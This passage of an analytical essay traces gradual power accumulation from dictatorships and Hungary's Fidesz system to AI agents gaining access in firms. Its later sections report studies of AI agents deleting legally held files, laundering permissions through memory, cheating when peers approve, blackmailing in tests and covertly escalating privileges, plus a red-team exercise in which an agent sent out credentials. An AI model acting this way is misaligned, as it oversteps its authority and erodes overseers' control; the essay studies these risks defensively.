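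While the dictator's allies are strong enough to credibly threaten a coup, that threat can restrain him. Svolik calls this a *contested* dictatorship. A dictator who keeps taking power and survives may reach an *established* dictatorship, in which the allies can no longer credibly threaten him.

A simplified calculation, with the numbers from the ten-step example, shows where that point lies. Suppose the allies stand to lose 40 and a coup costs them 10 whether or not it succeeds. They should attempt one only if:

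```
(chance that he is taking power) × (chance that a coup succeeds) × 40 > 10
```

If a coup has an 80% chance of success, the ruler's allies should act when they are more than 31% sure that he is taking power. At a 50% chance, they need to be more than 50% sure, and below 25%, even certainty is not enough. If they wait for proof, the chance of success may fall below 25% before they get it, but acting on every suspicion will sometimes mean overthrowing a ruler who took nothing. When Zinoviev and Kamenev openly challenged Stalin in 1925, only about a tenth of the voting delegates supported them.

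Dictators' allies also lack a court that could enforce their bargain. Boix and Svolik (2009) point out that any authority able to do so would itself limit the dictator's power, but they argue that parties and parliaments can still make power-sharing more stable. Even so, about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 violated official rules or established conventions, and about a third involved open violence, according to figures in Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016). A company's board can dismiss a director with a vote and rely on the courts to enforce it, so Svolik's point of no return should be harder for a director to reach, unless the director controls the board.

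### Elected leaders who weaken the checks on them

Voters can also remove a leader easily, but an elected leader may be able to make this harder by legal means. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls this *executive aggrandizement*. Elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time, each through a vote or a legal decree by a freely elected official. In Turkey, for example, a 2010 referendum let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over the body that oversees judges, and more than 3,000 judges lost their posts within six months.

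Bermeo's explanation for the weak resistance resembles the example of the five divided members. Changes to electoral districts are too technical to bring crowds into the streets. Judges and journalists who object seem to be defending their own interests, and a government can portray foreign-funded civic groups as foreign agents. Leaders also tend to attempt these changes when they have majority support and their opponents are already weak. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021), which draws on sixteen cases, likewise concludes that a series of small abuses divides and disorients the opposition.

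Some of the hesitation is reasonable. Bermeo notes that established democracies routinely change their laws on elections and the media, so it is hard to prove that a particular change has a harmful purpose. Some of the institutions under attack also protect corrupt politicians, so people who defend those institutions lose credibility.

Bermeo took comfort in gradual change leaving some institutions in place. She argued that opponents can win power back as long as elections remain competitive. One of her examples was Venezuela, where the opposition had just won a two-thirds majority in the legislature. That victory did little to help the opposition, because the Supreme Court, still loyal to the president, blocked the new legislature's decisions, and in 2017 the government set up a rival assembly that took over the legislature's powers.

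### Hungary's combination of ordinary rules

Hungary shows how such controls can work together. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to amend the constitution without any other party. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele (2013) used the word *Frankenstate* for a government that combines reasonable democratic institutions into an abusive whole. "No one part is objectionable; the horror emerges from the combinations," she wrote. An inspector who checked each part separately would therefore approve the whole government.

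Most of the provisions below come from Scheppele's later articles on Hungary:

| Provision | Why it looks reasonable alone | Effect in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Voters elect 106 of the 199 members of parliament in single-seat districts | Britain elects all its members this way | Rural districts, where Fidesz was strong, had as few as 30,000 voters and city districts up to 90,000, which helped it win two-thirds of the seats with less than half the vote |
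| The Constitutional Court may not review the content of constitutional amendments | Many courts lack this power | A party with two-thirds of the seats could write a rejected law into the constitution |
| Senior officials and judges serve terms of six, nine or twelve years | Long terms protect them from political pressure | Fidesz could fill the posts alone, with people who would stay after it lost an election |
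| A three-member Fiscal Council must consent to the budget | It can prevent reckless borrowing | Fidesz appointees could block a later government's budget |
| The president may dissolve a parliament that has not passed a budget by March 31 | It ends a deadlock | If the council blocked the budget, a Fidesz president could call a new election |

The last three provisions form a trap for any government that replaces Fidesz. In any year, two Fiscal Council members could refuse consent until the March deadline passed, and the president could then dissolve parliament. According to *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026), Orbán's government appointed all three members, whose terms end in 2029, 2031 and 2034.

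Fidesz had started overriding checks in its first year. In October 2010, the Constitutional Court annulled a retroactive tax on severance pay. Parliament had the votes to amend the constitution, and it limited the court's review of financial laws to a few grounds that such laws rarely violate, such as the right to life and freedom of thought. It also passed the tax again and extended it back five years (Halmai, 2018).

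A better checklist would have to cover combinations, and there are too many for any inspector to study. Hungarian parliaments need a two-thirds majority to change about 60 laws on important state institutions. Sixty laws make 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three, and the budget trap requires at least three provisions. It is more practical to start with a bad outcome, such as a new government that can't pass a budget, and look for provisions that could produce it.

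Outsiders did notice what was happening. Scheppele testified about Hungary to a US government commission in March 2013. The European Union objected to individual laws for years but did not begin withholding large sums until December 2022. By then Orbán had won three more elections, each with a two-thirds majority.

### The election of 2026

Orbán lost the election of April 12, 2026. Tisza, a new party led by former Fidesz member Péter Magyar, won 53.18% of the party-list vote and 141 of the 199 seats, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). Fidesz and its ally won 38.61% and 52 seats.

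Orbán's own electoral system produced much of this majority. *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele, 2026) explains that any party that won enough rural districts received a far larger share of the seats than of the vote. Magyar spent most of two years campaigning in the countryside, sometimes visiting six or eight villages in a day. *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski, 2026) notes that the result almost exactly mirrors 2022, when Fidesz won 54% of the vote and 67.8% of the seats.

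The result is evidence against the idea that a party can make its hold on office permanent by accumulating legal powers. Végh (2026), in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, concludes that such governments are more vulnerable than they look when the opposition adapts and is ready to exploit a loss of public support. But the opposition may also need the government to make mistakes. *Democracy in Trouble* compares democracies that survived executive aggrandizement with similar ones that broke down, and finds that leaders in the democracies that survived had made serious errors, including major policy blunders.

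Pieńkowski (2026) explains in *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* that a party can govern Hungary with 100 seats but needs 133 to amend the constitution or change the 60 or so protected laws. With nine fewer seats, Tisza would have taken office without the power to remove the officials Orbán had left behind.

Writing before the summer, Scheppele thought that even 141 seats might not be enough, because she expected President Tamás Sulyok, a Fidesz loyalist, to obstruct important reforms and refer amendments to a Constitutional Court full of Fidesz appointees. On July 13, parliament passed an amendment that ended his term, and he signed it within a week, according to The Straits Times' *Hungary's Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office* (2026). The amendment also made Constitutional Court judges retire at 70 and limited members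 of parliament to 12 years in office. By August, the government was moving quickly to dismantle Orbán's system, according to OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026).

Magyar was doing this with the same two-thirds power that Orbán had used. McCarthy (2026) argues in *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, that winning an election does not entitle Magyar to weaken constitutional and judicial barriers, which McCarthy believes protect Hungary from the European Union. Sadurski has little sympathy for Orbán, but he too doubts that using Fidesz's methods against it will be good for Hungarian democracy. Magyar's defenders can reply that Fidesz chose those officials to outlast its defeat, so leaving them in place would protect Orbán's power more than the rule of law. That is a good reason to remove them once, but it would not justify replacing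 them with Tisza loyalists on the same long terms.

Recoveries from this kind of rule are common, but they often don't last. Scheppele cites a 2025 study by Marina Nord and colleagues of countries that reversed a turn toward autocracy. Of the 39 whose democracies had broken down completely, 33 became democracies again. But another 2025 study, by Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr, found that 90% of the democracies that recovered in the past thirty years began sliding toward autocracy again within five years. In *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*, an interview for the European Center for Populism Studies, Scheppele called for changes to Hungary's electoral system as well as its courts. Until the electoral system changes, a party with little more than half the vote can still rewrite the constitution alone.

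### Which totals are dangerous

Most small increases in power are harmless, and many are useful, so resisting every one can do more harm than good. Suppose an organization receives 100 requests for more authority, and 5 of them would begin a harmful ten-step series. Resisting all 100 would cause a loss of 1,000 units and prevent a loss of 200. It would also block 95 requests that might have improved the organization's work.

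The forum post *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking* makes a related objection to fixed lines that people refuse to cross under any circumstances. It recommends them for keeping promises to oneself but advises against them when making rules for other people or organizations. That advice is too broad, since a firm rule against approving one's own payments is easy to apply and stops obvious abuses. But rules that make every change difficult also protect power that people have already accumulated. After Poland's governing party lost the 2023 election, a president and a constitutional tribunal loyal to it kept blocking the new government's judicial reforms. Three years later, that government had achieved little of what it had promised.

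A better test is to identify who could still take the power back without the holder's consent, and how much they would lose by doing so. In the ten-step example, suppose the sixth step also raises the members' loss from resisting to 50, up from 10. At that step, they can still give up 10 to save 20. One step later, they would have to give up 50 to save 16. The sixth step takes the same 4 from them as the others, so they would miss the change if they reviewed only the size of each step. Members who watch for changes in how much they would lose by reversing the increase can resist the sixth step and let the earlier ones pass.

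At Marta's firm, the corresponding step was probably to make her administrator of the approval software. If a colleague can also run it, the finance manager can have her rights withdrawn in an afternoon, but otherwise the firm can't safely remove her until it has trained a replacement. In Hungary, the long appointments and protected laws raised the number of seats needed to undo Fidesz's work from 100 to 133.

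Some power should be hard to reverse. Judges need protection from a government that dislikes their rulings, and central bankers need some protection from politicians who want low interest rates before an election. Such power is much less dangerous if its holders cannot expand it or choose their successors. Fidesz's two-thirds majority could do both, since it could rewrite the rules and appoint the people who interpreted them.

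Power that others can easily take back can still cause permanent harm. Marta could send €500,000 abroad in the afternoon, before anyone withdraws her rights, so the firm also needs limits on what she can do at once.

Reversibility is also hard to judge in advance. Scheppele knows Hungary's constitution well, but she still misjudged what its president would do a few weeks later. Marta's firm can judge reversibility more easily by having a colleague administer the software for a week.

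## Whether accumulation needs an intention behind it

If a colleague ran the approval software for a week, Marta's firm would learn whether it can do without her, but not whether she ever wanted to become hard to replace. Some people plan to gain power before they have any access, while others get access for ordinary reasons and later notice what they could do with it. Access can also build up without anyone intending one person to have so much of it.

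### Plan, opportunism and drift

A *plan* starts with an aim. If Caro is right, Moses wrote his 1937 amendments to keep his bridge authority from closing. In *opportunism*, ambition grows along with access. Kerviel began with bets that his manager knew about, and less than three years later he was hiding positions worth billions. *Drift* needs no ambition, as when Marta's rights grew because payments were late and a colleague was on leave.

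Most known insiders who did harm seem not to have planned it when they joined. A 2013 study by Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure found that only about 6% of the insiders it examined had joined in order to abuse their access. In the 2012 finance study, insiders worked for an average of more than five years before their first theft, a long wait for someone who took the job in order to steal. Infiltrators who prepared in advance may be harder to catch, and so missing from both studies. Still, vetting applicants would probably have prevented little of the known harm, because most of these insiders did not yet intend any.

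Drift can also make later opportunism possible. An honest clerk might drift into control of a firm's payments, fall into debt three years later, and steal from the firm. An investigator would look to the debt for a motive, but the clerk was able to steal because of earlier approvals that nobody questioned.

### Normalization of deviance

The best-known account of drift in an organization concerns safety, not power. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Engineers had known since the second shuttle flight, in 1981, that the gas could damage these rings. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why NASA had kept flying. She rejected the usual explanation that managers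 had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

The original design allowed for no damage to the rings. When some appeared, engineers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol tested how much of a ring could burn away before the seal failed. They found a wide margin and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Later flights came back with worse damage, and the engineers accepted that too, each time through NASA's official reviews. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes it as people coming to see a violation of safety norms as normal because no disaster follows, and stresses that it does not require villains.

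The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, thought the engineers' margin meant very little. The joint was not supposed to be damaged at all, so the damage showed that the engineers did not understand how it worked.

The engineers and managers also failed to put the whole record together. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that the cold might stiffen the rings. Managers looked only at the earlier flights with damaged rings and saw no clear link to temperature, since some of those flights had taken place in warm weather. The commission included the flights without damage and found that rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

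Vaughan's study shows that careful people can move a long way from their original standard if they judge each step against the previous one. Marta's manager may have judged her access this way. Making her the software's administrator in month nineteen was a small change for a clerk who already approved payments, but a huge one compared with her original access, which only let her read invoices. The study can't show how often normalization ends badly, because it explains a single case that was chosen for being a disaster, and organizations accept small anomalies all the time, usually without harm.

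### Experiments on gradual wrongdoing

Psychologists have tested whether small steps make people more willing to cheat. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment that David Welsh and colleagues published in 2015. They had 73 students solve math problems in three rounds, check their own answers and pay themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes on the papers let the researchers later check who had taken too much.

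UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill* describes an experiment by Welsh and colleagues in which three groups could earn money for correct answers over three rounds. One group could earn $2.50 per correct answer in every round. Another earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 per correct answer in the third. For the last group, the rate rose from $0.25 to $1.00 and then to $2.50, and this group cheated at twice the rate of the others. Welsh and colleagues think that people easily justify a small lapse and then find the next one easier to justify. They found the effect across four studies and three kinds of task, and reduced it by putting people in a more vigilant frame of mind.

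Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, reanalyzed another of these experiments, in which 92 people had 50 chances to report which side of a box contained more dots. Among those whose opportunities to cheat increased gradually, 26.1% (about 12 people) cheated at every one of the last opportunities, compared with 6.5% (about 3 people) of those who got their opportunities suddenly at the end. The gradual group also had more practice at cheating, which might explain some of the difference.

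Reeck and Ariely ran an experiment in which some participants saw a running count of their answers and others saw only their earnings. Of those who saw their answers, 10.3% cheated continuously, compared with 45.0% of those who saw their earnings. If this holds up, people behave better when they can see what their choices add up to. But a replication by other researchers would be valuable, because Ariely has faced allegations of fraud over a 2012 paper he wrote with Francesca Gino and others. Ariely and Gino both deny the allegations, as Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an Academic Scandal* notes.

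Bribery experiments have produced the opposite result. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which people were more likely to pay a severe bribe when they could do so at once than when they had paid minor ones first. In the first experiment, with 86 students, the odds were 4.82 times as high, according to Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*. This is possibly because people need only one excuse for a single large bribe but a new one for each bribe in a series. The slippery slope may therefore lead to petty cheating but not to serious corruption.

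An experiment on approvers would be more relevant to accumulation than one on cheaters. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked 76 people to approve or reject estimates of how much money was in pictured jars, each holding about $10. Participants earned money by approving, but they had to sign a statement that they believed the estimate was accurate to within 10%. Half saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to about $14, while the other half saw the estimates rise to that level by 40 cents a round. Gino and Bazerman reported that people accepted inflated estimates more readily after the gradual rise.

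This result should no longer count as evidence. A direct replication of a representative study from the paper, in which Max Bazerman took part, did not confirm the original finding. In February 2025, he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind papers written with Gino, that he no longer trusted the paper's claims or stood by them. The site also reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies and that Bazerman never had the raw data. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025, after an investigation of other papers concluded that she had manipulated data in at least four studies, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Gino denies any misconduct.

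All these experiments involve acts that people could recognize as dishonest. Someone who accepts a right granted by a manager has nothing to excuse, so the psychology of excuses may not explain authorized accumulation at all. Vaughan's account fits better, because the engineers she studied believed they were doing their jobs properly.

### Whether a learned avoidance of power would apply

If accumulation needs no bad intention, training AI models to have good intentions may not prevent it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

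1. Training teaches a model to avoid acts that it represents as seizing power, meaning acts that its internal processing classes as that kind of thing.
2. Ordinary steps, such as accepting a right that a manager offers, may not trigger that representation.
3. So the learned avoidance may not apply to a series of ordinary steps, even if they lead to the same control.

The low rates of power-seeking that Azarm and colleagues measured are what we would expect if training teaches this avoidance, but a model with no interest in power would also have low rates. Some evidence suggests that such avoidance depends on the circumstances. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, because the deadline made it much more willing to escalate. Its training seemed to have set a high threshold for escalation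 instead of forbidding it.

*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that ordinary steps can fail to trigger a model's caution. The paper tested 13 models small enough to run on one graphics processor. In one task, a model received ten requests to delete files and could delete each file, skip it or ask the user. The seventh file was under a legal hold, so the organization had to preserve it. In one version of the task, the third file was an ordinary one. In the other, the legal department had lifted a similar hold on the third file, so the model was right to delete it.

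This one correct decision made the models more likely to delete the file they should have kept. Across this task and two similar ones, violations rose from 84 to 813 in 1,536 runs for the most affected model, and from 1 to 45 in 192 runs for another. The violation rate rose in all 13 models, though in two of them the increase could have been due to chance.

Tian and colleagues then edited the record of a model's actions. If the record showed that the model had skipped the earlier file, the model became more likely to skip the later one. When the researchers asked before each action whether it was allowed, most models that went on to break the rule wrote that it was. Yet measurements of two models' internal activity showed that they still represented the restriction, even though they did not apply it to the decision.

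Repeated requests increase the risk that an agent accepts a right it should refuse, because a manager who keeps offering it needs only one yes. Suppose a model wrongly agrees to a request 5% of the time. If someone makes the request 14 times in separate sessions, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. The average chance is lower if the 5% rate varies between requests. If the model never agrees to half of the requests and agrees to the rest 10% of the time, the average chance after 14 attempts at each is about 39%.

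Tian and colleagues studied a hidden rule about particular items, not power, so their result supports the argument only by analogy. Other work suggests the problem is wider. In *AgentCanary* (2026), many agents handled isolated unsafe instructions far better than attacks made up of individually plausible steps. What an agent treats as normal can also depend on other agents. Among the agents that cheated in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), 13.7% called it normal practice if another agent had sent them a message in favor of cheating, compared with 3.4% if the other agent had stayed silent.

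### Replies to the argument

Models have read a great deal about Stalin's Secretariat and Moses's bridge authority, which a clerk like Marta might never have heard of, so they may recognize where a series of small grants is heading. But an agent that handles each request without a record of earlier ones can't see the series. Even an agent that recognizes the pattern may not act on it, just as some models registered a legal hold and deleted the file anyway. Recognition also protects an organization only if the model wants to avoid the outcome, since a model that wanted power could use the same history as a guide.

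Drift doesn't require a model to want anything, so it can happen even in a model with no aims beyond its current task. Access that it might use next year is worthless to such a model, which is a good reason to doubt that it would plan to accumulate access or become an opportunist.

An agent's own records can add to the drift. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes agents that summarize a long history of permissions and restrictions into memory and later act on permissions the history never contained. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found many ways to grant and check an agent's permissions but almost none to withdraw them as circumstances change.

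Even a model with entirely generous aims could end up with more power than the person it serves. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a hypothetical robot whose goal is to increase a person's power. The robot opens a series of boxes of switches, and each switch controls some part of the world. Suppose each box has ten switches, four with labels the person can read and six with labels only the robot can read. The robot hands over the four and moves on to the next box, because handing over the other six would waste time. After five boxes, the person has 20 switches and the robot has 30. Getting switches for itself was never the robot's goal, but it would use them if that were the only way to open the next box.

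The most encouraging reply is that training can cover ordinary steps too. Tian and colleagues trained their models on examples that paired a restricted item with a similar one whose restriction had ended, and almost every run afterwards was free of violations. Developers could address accumulation the same way, by training models on pairs of offers that look alike but differ in what they add up to. They would first have to work out which combinations are dangerous, which is also the hard part of writing separation-of-duties rules.

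### An experiment that could settle it

An experimenter could offer an agent all of Marta's powers, either together or one at a time over many tasks, with a plausible reason for each. In a further version, the agent would see a full list of its current rights before every new offer. The experimenter would count how often it declines or warns someone about the combination. The competing views predict different results:

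| View | All at once | One at a time | One at a time, with a full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model avoids only obvious seizures of power | Often objects | Rarely objects | Rarely objects |
| The model would object to the total if it could see it | Often objects | Rarely objects | Objects more as the list grows |
| The model recognizes the pattern unaided | Often objects | Objects more as the series continues | Objects more as the list grows |
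| The model has learned no avoidance of power | Rarely objects | Rarely objects | Rarely objects |

The experiment would also need a series of harmless rights, to check that the agent objects to dangerous combinations and not just to having many rights. To test for long-term aims, the experimenter could tell some agents that their rights will end with the task and others that their rights will continue afterward. An agent that wants power for later should seek more rights if it expects to keep them, while accumulation through drift should be the same in both groups. The test should include models from several developers, since rule-breaking in the simulated societies of *Emergence World* (2026) depended much more on the underlying model than on the agent's role.

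No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this comparison. Tian and colleagues varied a single earlier step, as this test requires, but measured whether the agent later broke a rule. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) is closer in subject, but it covers reasonable-looking steps that together exceed the agent's authorization, which Marta's never did.

### Gradual disempowerment

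Drift could also happen to a whole society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seeking power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the observation that institutions such as firms and governments serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people as workers and taxpayers. If AI does most of the work, institutions will depend on people much less. Deliberate control will then weaken too, because people without wages have less to spend and cannot gain much by going on strike. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want.

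Each step in this process could be an ordinary business decision. A company that keeps close human control over its AI systems may lose customers to a faster rival that does not. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing politics and public opinion, which makes the trend harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people remain rich but no longer direct the economy, and a worse one in which they cannot afford land, energy or food. They think the loss of control could be permanent and might lead to extinction.

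An access review would not catch this, because no single agent needs to hold much power. Every system could have exactly the rights its task requires, and every owner could be satisfied.

One objection is that somebody still owns the AI systems. If the systems do what their owners want, power moves from workers to owners, who are also human. That would be a serious problem, but not a loss of human control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI work may become too fast and complex for owners to oversee, and that owners who try will fall behind their competitors. This reply is strongest if there are many competing owners, each of whom would lose by slowing down alone. A few very large owners could more easily agree to keep control, though everyone else would then depend on them.

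Critics can also question how capable and widespread AI would have to become. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three things people could lose: freedom from illegitimate control, the ability to build a good life, and humanity's influence over the direction of civilization. Bales concludes that the most radical losses would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. He was writing about AI systems that actively seize power, and AI has become far more capable since then. But the gradual version also requires AI to replace people in almost every role, because people can refuse to do important work that institutions still need them for.

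Finally, institutions may serve people they do not need. Democracies spend heavily on pensions and health care for retired people, most of whom no longer work, but retired people can vote, and their societies still depend on their children's work. Countries with large oil revenues are a closer comparison, because their governments can manage without taxing their citizens much. Several Gulf monarchies became rich from oil and give their citizens little say in government. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

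## How AI agents gain access and influence in organizations

A society would come to depend on AI through many separate decisions in firms and government offices, a lot of them about what a particular agent may access. An agent can do little until it can log in, so its access usually starts with an account.

### Whose account the agent uses

The quickest way to set up an agent is to let it work under an employee's login. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes employees who direct agents to folders and internal systems and give them a task. These agents inherit the employee's permissions, and often nobody approves their actions after the first instruction.

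Suppose a finance manager lets an agent use the manager's login to check invoices. The agent can then also approve payments and read salary files, which have nothing to do with invoices. The firm's logs record everything the agent does as the manager's work. If the manager is promoted, the agent gets the manager's new access rights on the same day.

The firm could give the agent its own account instead of a user's login, or choose an arrangement in between. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, never receives the user's passwords. It gets a temporary credential with narrower rights for each session, and revoking that credential leaves the user's own access intact. A permanent account is easier to inspect than a borrowed login, but it can gradually accumulate unneeded permissions, a problem known as privilege creep.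 An agent given its own account also keeps any borrowed login that nobody withdraws.

An agent that works for several people can also undermine the rule that two people must authorize a payment. The head of purchasing might ask it to set up a supplier, and the finance manager might later ask it to approve a payment to that supplier. The payment system records two authorized people, which satisfies the rule, but if both simply accept what the agent prepares, the agent has controlled the whole payment.

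### How connections, passwords and memory add up

The invoice agent's access can keep growing after it has an account, as in this invented sequence:

| Extension | Reason for it | What it adds | Where the firm could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account that can read invoices | The agent has to check them | Reading invoices | The agent's list of rights |
| A connection to the accounts department's mailbox | It can ask suppliers for missing details | Reading all the mail there and writing to outsiders in the firm's name | The mailbox settings |
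| A saved password for the bank's website | Payment runs can start overnight | Whatever the password allows, perhaps including changes to payment limits | A password store or a configuration file |
| Notes that it keeps between tasks | It stops asking the same questions | Information that outlasts the task it came from | The notes |
| Permission to pass work to a bookkeeping agent | The ledger stays up to date | Ledger entries, made by an agent with the right to make them | The other agent's list of rights |
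| A weekly summary for the finance manager | The manager has no time to read every invoice | Influence over what the manager looks into | No list of rights |

Someone reviewing the agent's own account would find only the first of these. To find the rest, they would have to search at least four other places, which different people probably manage.

A connection can also allow more than its approver intended. Cowork needed to contact Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic put them on the list of approved destinations. An outsider then showed that files could be sent through this connection to a stranger's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed the problem and now suggests treating approval of a destination as permission for everything that can be done there. It also warns that a tool on someone else's server can change its behavior after a customer approves it, so an agent's access can grow without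 any new approval.

Stored credentials are risky even when an agent does exactly as instructed. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a set of routine-looking instructions that included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude could reach the credentials because they were on the machine where it worked, and it sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

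Memory makes an agent's access rights harder to withdraw. If an agent that processes invoices has access to personnel files for a week and takes notes on them, ending the access doesn't delete the notes. Anthropic expects this problem to grow because agents are keeping a growing share of their working information from one session to the next.

When agents pass work to each other, information can gain credibility. An agent may trust a helper agent's report more than the document the helper read, because the report came from inside the system. For example, if a supplier's email falsely says that the firm has approved new bank details, an agent handling invoices might doubt the email but accept a helper's summary of it.

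### Approvals that people stop checking

People are supposed to limit agents' access and influence by approving what they do. Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it changed a file or ran a command, and Anthropic found that they approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic also found that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them, which it calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The 93% figure alone doesn't show this, since most of the requests may have deserved approval.

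Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They watch for signs that the work is going wrong instead of checking each step. This takes less effort, but it works only if they are paying attention and can recognize a problem. If the agent's access grew through a series of extensions that each seemed reasonable, they would see no reason to interrupt.

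Anthropic responded by putting Claude Code in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach, which cut the number of permission requests by 84%. It also built an "auto mode", in which software decides on many requests in the user's place and catches about 83% of overeager actions before they happen. The sandbox fits the argument about accumulation better, because someone has to decide in advance what the agent may reach, while auto mode still judges actions one at a time.

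These figures come from programmers approving commands. Much less is known about how closely managers check an agent's summaries and recommendations, in which mistakes are harder to see. If the invoice agent reads 200 invoices and tells the manager about five, the manager can check those five but has no reason to open the other 195. The manager still has the formal right to decide which invoices to question, but the agent makes most of that decision by choosing which ones to report.

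An agent's summaries can also affect how much access it gets. Before letting it approve small payments, a careful manager would ask how many mistakes it has made. If the answer comes from the agent's weekly summary, the firm is relying on the agent's own account to decide how far to trust it. This can go wrong even if the agent reports honestly, because an agent that overlooked a mistake while checking an invoice will probably leave it out of the summary too.

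### Agents in companies and government

A company's attitude toward giving AI agents access can change quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. It said such access had since become routine and had made its developers more productive. Anthropic thinks that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing as access expands. It also says that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, companies lose more by not deploying them. That gives any company a reason to keep expanding agents' access.

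The US government is also adopting AI quickly. According to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, the military's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has reached more than 1.3 million users. Staff can build their own agents on it, and these agents may work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data. The military has also put AI models on its classified networks. The National Security Agency reportedly uses models that are not generally available to look for weaknesses in computer systems, and the military reportedly uses AI to identify and rank targets in live operations.

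The number of users shows how many people could give an agent access, but not how many have done so or how much any one agent can reach. The memorandum also points to a gap in the rules. Most US insider-risk policies define an insider as a person or as personnel, so the programs that vet and monitor staff may not cover an agent with the same access. Official definitions of authorized access can also include a "special understanding" of an organization, which a model could acquire without any new permission by reading an agency's documents all day.

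Outside government, many of the available figures come from companies that sell security products. A 2025 survey by SailPoint, an identity security company, found widespread use of agents and gaps in policy, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agents Are Creating Insider Security Threat Blind Spots, Research Finds*. The finding is plausible, but SailPoint sells tools for closing such gaps, so the survey is weak evidence of how large they are.

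### Standards for identifying agents

An organization can't add up an agent's access rights unless it knows which accounts and actions belong to that agent. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, introduced in 2025, gives each agent its own identifier. According to TechRepublic, a company can attach conditions to the agent's access, limit it to what the agent needs, and manage it from creation to removal. This should help with agents the company knows about, but an agent that an employee runs under a personal login still appears under the employee's name.

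Standards bodies had a partial answer to that problem before agents became common. In 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a standard for *token exchange*. A token is a digital pass that a program shows to get access. The standard lets a program *impersonate* a user, so that other systems can't tell the two apart, or act by *delegation*, using a token that names both the user and the program. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on how organizations could apply such standards to AI agents, and asked for comments.

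Delegation would help Marta's firm with the agent that serves both department heads. The payment system could detect that the agent requesting approval of the payment had also set up the supplier, and could apply a rule to refuse the request.

But the agent might pass the approval to a helper agent. The token can list everyone in the chain, including the agent that passed the work on. Under the 2020 standard, however, systems decide on access by considering only the user and the *current* program, and earlier programs in the chain are listed for information only. The firm would have a record that one agent was involved in both halves of the payment, but a system that followed the standard would not use that record to stop the payment.

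Better identification can show that an agent holds 40 rights across six systems, but someone still has to answer the harder question of whether that is too many for one agent.

### Tests of whether models overreach

Experiments on AI agents have mostly tested whether a model will take a single step it shouldn't. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* cites several from 2025. In Anthropic's experiments on "agentic misalignment", models resorted to blackmail. Schoen and colleagues observed *covert privilege escalation*, in which a model secretly tries to use an off-limits tool. The memorandum cautions that such behavior in artificial tests designed to provoke it may not carry over to real use.

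These experiments are relevant to what an agent might do with its access, and covert escalation is also a way to gain more access. But each of these acts is a single overreach, so the experiments, like the benchmark by Azarm and colleagues, don't cover a model that only accepts what managers offer it.

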